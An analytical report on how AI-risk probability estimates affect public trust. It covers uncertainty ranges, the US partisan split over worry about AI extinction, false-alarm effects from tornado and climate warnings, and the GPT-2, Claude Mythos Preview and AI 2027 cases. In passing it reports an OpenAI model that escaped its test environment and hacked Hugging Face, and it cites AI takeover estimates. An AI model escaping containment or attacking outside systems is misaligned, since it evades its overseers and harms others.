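Results from other fields are mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite research in which people judged intelligence forecasters more credible after a terrorist attack if the forecasters had stated their uncertainty. They also cite similar findings about investment forecasts. In a study of geological forecasts, stating uncertainty made no detectable difference. Overall, a single figure sometimes earns slightly more trust at first, but it tends to lose more trust when the forecast turns out wrong.

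### From unemployment to extinction

None of these experiments used an estimate about AI. Their results apply to AI risk only if people read a range around a probability the same way they read a range around a count. The range around an unemployment figure shows how far the estimate could plausibly be from the true number. Hinton's 10% to 20% doesn't estimate a true number of this kind. A single probability such as 10% already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, and a range adds uncertainty about that probability.

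How people respond to a risk estimate could depend on whether they think the question has a knowable answer or is a matter of chance. Rude (2023) predicted that experts would seem more credible with a narrow prediction when the answer is knowable, and with a range when the outcome depends on chance. People could see extinction from AI either way. One person may think that a good enough engineer could work out whether superintelligence would be safe, while another may think it comes down to luck.

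The results would also have to hold for speakers whom the public distrusts and suspects of profiting from fear. Most of the experiments used official reports, civil servants or statistical models. The vaccine study is mildly encouraging because its participants didn't penalize a government representative for giving a range, even though they rated their trust in the government's handling of the pandemic at only 2.13 out of 5.

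A larger obstacle is that much of the uncertainty about AI comes from experts contradicting one another. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes an experiment that tested how people judged sources on whether aluminum is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People found the sources less credible when half of the experts said there was a link and half said there wasn't than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Amodei's 10% to 25% is one person's uncertainty, but a list of many people's P(doom) values shows that they disagree, so the reassuring results about ranges may not apply to it. Disagreement doesn't always damage trust, though, since other studies in the review found that trust could rise when outside researchers pointed out the uncertainty.

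Explaining to readers that tentative results are acceptable in science might help maintain trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research in which articles that seemed more tentative also seemed less credible, until readers saw a message making that argument. The research didn't vary how tentative the articles were, so it can't show that tentativeness made them seem less credible.

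The findings about failed forecasts are the hardest to apply to AI risk. In the vaccine study, later research contradicted the announcement within a week. No such result can contradict a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Extinction would leave nobody to lose trust, and survival is the likelier outcome under that estimate, though people may still treat it as a false alarm.

Researchers can, however, revise their estimates, and the public can notice. Hinton, for example, has shortened his timeline. His revision is more like the reversed COVID-19 projections than the vaccine announcement, because he changed his forecast before the event could confirm or refute it. Someone who had heard the earlier figure stated as fact would have more reason to feel misled than someone who had heard that it was a guess and might change.

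## Whether AI risk is becoming a partisan issue

The share of a country's people who worry about AI can stay flat while liberals grow more worried and conservatives less. It can also rise when only one side changes its mind, which seems to have happened in the United States. In September 2026, pollsters found far more worry about AI on the left than on the right. A few months earlier, university researchers had reported that AI was not a polarized issue.

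Polarization means a widening gap between groups, so showing it takes measurements from at least two points in time. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worry about AI this year. The parties have polarized if both were at 50% five years ago, but not if the figures were the same then. Researchers often use the word for any gap. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, uses "polarization" to describe Republican officials supporting AI regulation less than Democratic officials did, but it also reports some signs that the difference was shrinking.

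Disagreement among experts and hostility between parties are both different from a partisan split over AI risk. Hinton and LeCun disagree sharply about the danger of AI, but their dispute isn't about party politics. A Democrat can also despise Republicans and still agree with them about AI.

### The gap changed direction

In Pew surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025. Democrats had become more concerned since 2021 and Republicans less concerned since 2023, so opinion had become less polarized by party.

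The clearest evidence of polarization comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, conservatives were three percentage points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, they were 17 points less likely. Nearly all of this 20-point swing came from liberals becoming more concerned. Even if each poll had included only 350 liberals and 350 conservatives, chance would rarely produce a swing of more than about ten points.

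| Question | Pollster and dates | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, 2023 and June 2025 | 46%, then 51% | 59%, then 50% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov, 2023 and September 2026 | 42%, then 61% | 45%, then 44% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March and June–July 2026 | 45%, then 41% | 38%, then 36% |
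| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, same dates | 77%, then 80% | 53%, then 58% |

The gaps in the last two rows hardly changed. The two parties moved in the same direction. For example, opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. These answers don't show the parties diverging over AI in the first half of 2026, though none of the questions was about extinction.

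A smaller partisan gap over extinction existed before September. In a YouGov poll of 2,177 adult citizens conducted between February 18 and March 1, 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't name AI, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap. In a poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The poll sampled 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). This is only one poll, and these figures count only people who said "very serious", so the parties could be closer if milder answers were included.

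### Why other surveys found agreement

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue". In its survey of 2,519 adults, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans called AI very or extremely risky for society. Answers differed more by age. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57.4% gave that answer, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 or over.

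(The report's summary makes the parties look further apart on benefits than they were. It says that 84.2% of Republicans and 74.1% of Democrats expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society, but the report's own table puts both at about 76%. The 84.2% is the Republican figure for risk, so someone probably copied the wrong number.)

Timing explains part of the conflict with YouGov. Eom and colleagues published in June 2026 but interviewed people from October 7 to 16, 2025, eleven months before YouGov found the 17-point gap. Clearer Thinking's survey, which the technical report by Travis M. also dates to October 2025, likewise found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. The two surveys are good evidence that worry about AI was not partisan that autumn, but they don't show whether that changed afterward.

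Survey wording probably explains some of it too. Before rating AI's risks, the Wisconsin respondents read a description that mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces, and music recommendations. People with those examples in mind are judging something quite different from the risk that AI ends humanity.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six mostly Republican states. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters. The institute had already campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws, so it had an interest in the result. But the finding is believable, because protecting children is popular in both parties and a voter can support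 it without having thought about extinction.

Polls from a single month show how much the question matters. In September 2026, the gap between left and right ranged from 7 points to 36:

| Answer, September 2026 | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
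| Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The top and bottom rows come from *Trump and AI* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. The row on speed comes from the AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, in which most people in both parties also wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that only 9% of Americans opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Even if every one of those opponents was a Republican, nearly three-quarters of Republicans would not be opposed, assuming Republicans are a third of the public.

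Americans in both parties therefore mostly want AI made safe. They disagree more about how serious the danger is and how fast to develop AI, and they disagree most about the president.

### What could have moved liberals

Any explanation has to account for liberals becoming much more worried while conservatives stayed about where they were.

The September warnings may have widened the party gap, but they probably didn't open it, because YouGov's question about "a technology" showed a gap six months before Hubinger's post. The dates also fit poorly with the idea that published probabilities frightened people. If they did, worry should rise soon after a figure spreads, and it should rise on both sides unless conservatives hear the figures less often or don't believe them. But Americans' overall concern about extinction by AI was falling in 2023 and 2024, when estimates such as Hinton's were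 already circulating.

Some evidence suggests that conservatives are less inclined to believe people who warn of AI catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

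For August, the firm replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. That effect can't be attributed to the new account alone, because the firm also rewrote other parts of the script and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country. If the result holds, a description of a real incident may divide Americans less than an executive's warning.

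Party leaders may also be causing the partisan gap, since people often adopt their party's position on a new issue or reject the other party's. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes President Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes." Trump also attacked the "so-called doomers" online in the week after Coxon's resignation. If leaders are the cause, the gap should be largest where they have taken a clear side, and people who follow politics closely should have changed their views first.

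The September polls fit the prediction about clear sides, since the partisan gap was small on safety in general and large on the speed of development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. Its headline claims that fear of China is causing polarization, which the poll doesn't show. None of these polls shows whether people who follow politics closely changed their views first.

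This explanation fits the dates only if the important event came well after Trump returned to office in January 2025, because the parties were still level in surveys that June and October. Toscano and Stone describe a later fight that could be that event. Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a light federal framework instead. The next extinction question, in February 2026, showed Democrats ahead.

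But leaders' positions can only guide voters who know what those positions are. Rothschild describes Democratic politicians as having no unified plan, and Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans more on AI, by 42% to 40%, but a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage". Conservatives are also no less worried about extinction than they were in 2023, so Trump's influence would have to work by alarming liberals or by preventing a rise in worry among conservatives.

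A related idea is that people worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of controlling it. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans were the more worried party under President Biden, and liberals became the more worried side under Trump. If this idea is right, the gap should reverse under the next Democratic president. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

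Attitudes to technology companies changed at roughly the right time for distrust of them to explain liberals' worry. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic's gap was one point. If distrust is the explanation, liberals' worry should be strongest for the companies they dislike, and a warning about OpenAI's models should divide the parties more than the same warning about Anthropic's.

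These reputations are hard to separate from party politics. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which could explain why its reputation didn't shift to the right along with OpenAI's. Democrats may also have come to think less of OpenAI because they had become more afraid of AI, rather than the reverse.

Finally, different people may now call themselves liberal. If worried moderates started to use the label, the share of liberals who are concerned would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. But the shift would have to be very large. Of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were concerned. To reach 61% through newcomers alone, 49 concerned people would have to join them. If the rise came only from people dropping the label, 31 of the 58 unconcerned liberals would have to drop it. A shift in who identifies as liberal may account for a few points of the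 19-point rise, but hardly for all of it.

Age could add a few more points. Among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share rose by no more than four points in any older group. If a quarter of liberals are under 30 and fear of extinction grew by the same 16 points among them, the share of all liberals who fear extinction would rise by four points.

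Liberals also use AI less than conservatives. YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used it regularly in March 2026, compared with 28% of very conservative Americans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI might reassure people, but people who fear it may also avoid it.

Judging by the available dates, party conflict over AI policy is the most likely main cause, with dislike of the AI companies also contributing. This judgment rests on a handful of polls with different questions. It would be much weaker if YouGov's figures from 2024 and 2025 showed liberals becoming more worried than conservatives before the parties had taken sides.

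### The same warning from different speakers

An experiment could give better evidence than dates, but a search found none that randomly attached a party's or company's name to an AI warning. In the closest one, Toscano and Stone told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held a certain position on AI, assigning the party and position at random, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters in strongly Republican states said they were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, even though Republican leaders were pushing to block them, so these voters evidently weren't just following their leaders. However, the experiment measured how a position affects a candidate's appeal, not how a party label affects fear of AI, and Toscano and Stone advise treating reported changes of vote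 with some skepticism.

Respondents also said whether they agreed with quotations from Altman, Pope Leo XIV, Republican senator Josh Hawley and others, with the names removed. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have measured how much the speaker affects agreement.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2013 study by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus whose design researchers could borrow. They varied the strength of the arguments people read and whether people saw no party positions, positions without a sharp party divide, or polarized ones. In a version about AI, everyone could read the same claim, that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, attributed to an unnamed researcher, an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, or a Democratic or Republican senator. If the figure itself divides people, liberals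 and conservatives should react differently even when the speaker is the unnamed researcher. If party leaders cause the divide, the differences should be biggest when the speaker is a senator. If companies cause it, reactions should depend on whether the employee works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other countries are a useful comparison because people there heard the same figures but have different party leaders. The evidence so far is thin. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares Germany with the United States and describes the regulation of online content as less politicized in Germany, but it deals with AI content moderation rather than extinction risk. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings, but an overall rise doesn't show whether left and right moved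 together. If worry about extinction had risen sharply since 2023 among left-wing but not right-wing British voters, American party politics would be a poor explanation for the same pattern in the United States.

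## Whether unfulfilled warnings weaken later ones

If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2031, people in either party may decide that the warnings of September 2026 were a false alarm, even though Hubinger's ten-year period doesn't end until 2036. The next warning might then get less attention, even if it was based on better evidence.

The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is when people respond less to a warning because the events predicted in earlier warnings didn't happen. The boy in the fable lies about the wolf, but an honest forecaster can cause the same reaction. When a predicted event doesn't happen, people can't easily tell whether the forecaster lied, made a mistake or helped prevent the event.

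### Why nothing happened

Sometimes the forecaster was simply wrong. A preacher who announces that the world will end on Tuesday has no defense on Wednesday.

A forecaster who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, that alone can't show that 10% was too high, just as one dry day can't show that a 10% chance of rain was wrong.

A correct warning can also look mistaken afterward if it prompts people to prevent the danger. The best-known example is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power plants and air traffic control could fail at midnight on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, finding and fixing the problem, and very little went wrong when the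 date arrived.

People still disagree about why the Y2K bug caused so few serious problems. Skeptics such as the economist John Quiggin have pointed out that countries and small firms that prepared little also had few problems. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, has argued that the repairs averted serious failures. Countries that started late could use software that others had already fixed, and many of them depended less on computers. A few errors got through. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

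Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is a sensible test, but the results are hard to interpret because the two groups shared software. Both sides may also be partly right, since fixing a bank's payment system could have prevented a disaster even if much of the other spending was wasted.

The same dispute could easily arise over AI. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. If no takeover happens, safety researchers could credit their own work and skeptics could say the danger was never real. His numbers would be compatible with either view. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, predicts that people will lose trust quickly once forecasts repeatedly "fail" in this way, but offers no measurements.

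### A 10% estimate after ten quiet years

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. A reader trusts them equally, giving each a 50% chance of being the one with the right number. Ten years later, nothing has happened. The first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99%, so the reader should now give the first forecaster this chance of being right:

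0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.476, or about 48%

Ten quiet years have cost the first forecaster only about two percentage points of the reader's trust. The loss is much bigger if the reader heard a stronger claim. In this table, the second forecaster always says 1%:

| What the reader heard from the first forecaster | Chance that claim gave to a quiet decade | Reader's trust in the first forecaster afterward |
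|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| "AI will cause a catastrophe" | 0% | 0% |

When a headline turns "10%" into "will", the forecaster therefore loses credibility that they would have kept with the original estimate. The estimate may have been reasonable, but a reader who saw only the headline can't know that. Few people take headlines literally, so they may read "will" as about 90%, but even then the forecaster's share falls to 9%.

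Repeated unfulfilled warnings do reduce trust. Suppose the first forecaster gave 10% and the second 1% for each of a series of unrelated disasters, and a reader began by trusting them equally. If none of the disasters happened, it would take 24 warnings for the reader's trust in the first forecaster to fall below 10%. A single disaster would have a much larger effect in the other direction. If the first disaster in the series happened, that trust should rise from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%.

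Changing the date does similar damage. Most of the decade in Hubinger's estimate comes after 2030, so humanity's survival until then should hardly change anyone's opinion of him. But someone who had heard that AI would kill everyone by 2030 could conclude in 2031 that the warning was wrong.

These calculations describe how a careful reader should react. Most of the evidence on how people actually react comes from weather warnings.

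### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, even when one strikes just outside the area. A place's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

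This is the most worrying result in the research, because it measures deaths rather than opinions. But it doesn't show that the victims ignored a warning. Storms in some areas may be harder to forecast, which could make warnings there both less accurate and less useful, even to people who obey them.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) came closer to observing behavior by asking people, within a month of each event, what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's estimates of how common false alarms were had no detectable relationship with the actual ratio. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the ratio accurately, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

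People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. Some counted any forecast that wasn't exactly right, others considered whether their own property had been at risk, and some thought the term meant a siren going off by accident.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016, and compared the answers with each county's record of warnings and false alarms. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones.

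The respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. On average, they thought 39% were false alarms, but the average in their counties was about 87%. This helps explain why the actual record didn't affect them. The survey is also a weaker test because few respondents lived anywhere with reliable warnings, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

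False alarms didn't make people angrier, either. Respondents mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful when a tornado didn't arrive. Fifty-eight percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. These are predictions, though, and people often mispredict their own behavior.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at triggering action over time. Research on tornado warnings is less consistent, and it is an imperfect guide to AI risk because people in tornado country know that tornadoes are real. Tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on a single day in April 2011. Nobody has seen an AI cause human extinction, so after a false alarm there is less to remind people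 that the danger may still exist.

### False alarms in the laboratory

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that controlled how many false alarms each person got. Psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised most of them, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt. They analyzed the results of 354 students.

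Salting pays when the chance of a freeze is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. The table combines results from LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The compliance score compares students' decisions with those of students who got no advice, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of a freeze at which the program advised salt | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
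|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings (68%) | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. When the precautions are minor and the disaster would be severe, good advice will usually seem wrong afterward.

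In a controlled experiment on weather decisions, students trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less when it produced nine more false alarms than the best advice did. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the researchers called the effect moderate, but said it was the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in such an experiment.

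Giving fewer warnings did not solve the problem. At the 40% threshold, students reported the most trust but stopped following the advice, probably because they had received no warning of most of the freezes. A forecaster who withholds warnings to protect their reputation can apparently lose influence too.

Stating the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students who got the best advice, those who also saw the probability had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who saw only the recommendation. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed eleven false alarms but made no significant difference.

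*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared flat recommendations with stated probabilities more directly. In its first study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. When protection was expensive and usually not worth buying, a stated probability was better at persuading students to buy it when they should. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of flat recommendations, which makes them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. That fits the calculation about "10%" and "will", although recommending precautions isn't quite the same as claiming that disaster is certain.

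*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes an online experiment in Britain in which some participants received forecasts that exaggerated the chance of an extreme season. These participants got a false alarm in nearly half of their seasons, compared with about one in eight for those who got accurate forecasts. They then spent less on protection when warned. But this effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability, so people who had experienced many false alarms still responded more strongly to an 80% warning than to a 60% one.

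In all three experiments, people could judge the forecasts against at least several outcomes, and sometimes dozens. People can't get that kind of repeated feedback on predictions of extinction, but they can on smaller predictions about AI.

### Climate deadlines

Climate change has a longer record of warnings that set a date for catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, studied 79 such forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from Carnegie Mellon University. About 43% of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, said some of his predictions of environmental collapse had "near certainty".

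Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can undermine public trust in the underlying science, much of which is solid. They measured how visible the forecasts were online, not whether trust fell, and found that forecasts that expressed no uncertainty about the date had more search results. This may be partly because of who made them. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and non-scientists in less than half, and the non-scientists included Prince Charles, whose forecasts would get many search results because he is famous.

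Counting expired dates can also be unfair to a forecaster, because a deadline for action can pass before the disaster is due. Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act in time. A warning that a ship must turn within a minute to miss an iceberg can be correct even if the minute passes without a collision. But Charles weakened his case by setting a new deadline after the old one had passed, since that implied there had still been time to act.

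As long as anyone is alive to check, every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed will have failed to come true, however well the forecasters judged the odds. These failures are good evidence against forecasters who were certain, but only weak evidence against those who said 10%.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have issued warnings of their own. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible fake news, and released only a smaller version. AbuAssar's summary, *OpenAI's GPT-2*, quotes the company as citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and calling the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Headlines said OpenAI considered the model "too dangerous to release", which makes the decision sound more like a settled judgment than an experiment.

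OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never occurred. OpenAI hadn't said how likely they were, so the outcome can't show whether it had misjudged the risk or taken a reasonable precaution against unlikely harms.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations on April 7, 2026, critics remembered GPT-2. Within a day, surprisetalk (2026), a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, reposted Slate's 2019 article about OpenAI's decision about that model, and a commenter proposed compiling such moments. Two months later, after Anthropic had publicly released a version with added safeguards, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the companies' routine as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that the world had not ended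 and that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts.

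Outside evaluations mostly supported the claim that the model was a real advance, but they didn't support every claim about its danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" and found significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

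In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a large jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws, because the organizations with access had also spent much more on looking for them. Some critics found Rob Wiblin's video on the model too alarmist. He replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

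GPT-2 was therefore a poor guide to Mythos, at least to its ability to attack software. Marcus is right that there was no catastrophe in those two months, but Anthropic had kept the model from the public while others used it to repair software, so successful prevention could also explain the quiet. Skeptics had a better argument in GPT-5.5, because this OpenAI model matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch didn't cause a catastrophe either.

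Some of the doubt about Anthropic is older than the GPT-2 false alarm, so the false alarm can't explain all of it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written a day or so after OpenAI's announcement, reported a mostly negative reaction from academics who worked on language software. Some of them already thought OpenAI was seeking media attention, months before anyone could know whether the feared harms would occur. People who distrusted the warning in 2019 may have used it in 2026 as an example to support a view they already held.

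The memory of GPT-2 didn't stop others from acting either. Eleven organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Anthropic's program to find and repair flaws, and more than 40 others got access to the model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time. These people had technical evidence to judge, so their reaction doesn't show how the general public would respond to a warning it can't check.

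### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, shows how a forecast can acquire a deadline its authors didn't intend. Published in April 2025, it tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030.

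Many people took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. The authors later explained on their website that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028.

The year someone considers most likely for AGI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and 45% later or never. If every later year gets less than 25%, 2027 is the most likely year. The median is 2028, because the total passes 50% that year. But this person also sees a 65% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

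An invented example shows how misreading a forecast can damage the forecaster's reputation. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a skeptic gave it 5%, and a reader trusts them equally, at 50% each. If AGI doesn't arrive, the reader's trust in the forecaster should fall only to 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.95), or about 41%. A reader who thought the forecaster had promised AGI by then would lower it to 0%.

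In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The Guardian reported in a January 2026 headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". According to the article, the forecast for AI that can program on its own had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The article also said that the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction, so the headline had attached the delay to a different event. The revision also looked larger than it was because the article measured it from 2027 instead of from the authors' later medians.

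In April 2026, Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median forecast for fully automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who saw only the January headline would think the forecasters had backed down, when they had revised their estimates in both directions as new evidence came in. Frequent revisions could somewhat reduce trust in them, as reversed projections did in the COVID-19 experiments, but forecasters who never changed their minds would be less useful.

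As of December 2026, it is too early to call *AI 2027* a false alarm, because the year in its title hasn't begun.

A search found no study that measured a loss of credibility after GPT-2, Mythos Preview or *AI 2027*. Measuring that would have required asking the same people, before and after, how much they trusted the speakers. The complaints on Hacker News and in newsletters show that some people remember old warnings, but they don't show how many people trust new ones less as a result.

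Some people who worry about AI expect the public to relax when nothing happens. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who made arguments of this kind, including that the absence of past catastrophes breeds complacency. Such complacency could exist even if nobody had ever given a warning, so anyone blaming it on exaggerated forecasts would first have to separate it from the false-alarm effect.

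## Whether to publish, qualify or withhold an estimate

Researchers who keep their estimates private avoid having them misquoted or later remembered as failed predictions. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), published in the week after Hubinger's post, asks people who work at AI companies to stop giving such figures. Gold, an engineer who builds computing infrastructure for AI, accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain how things could go wrong without giving "a made-up probability".

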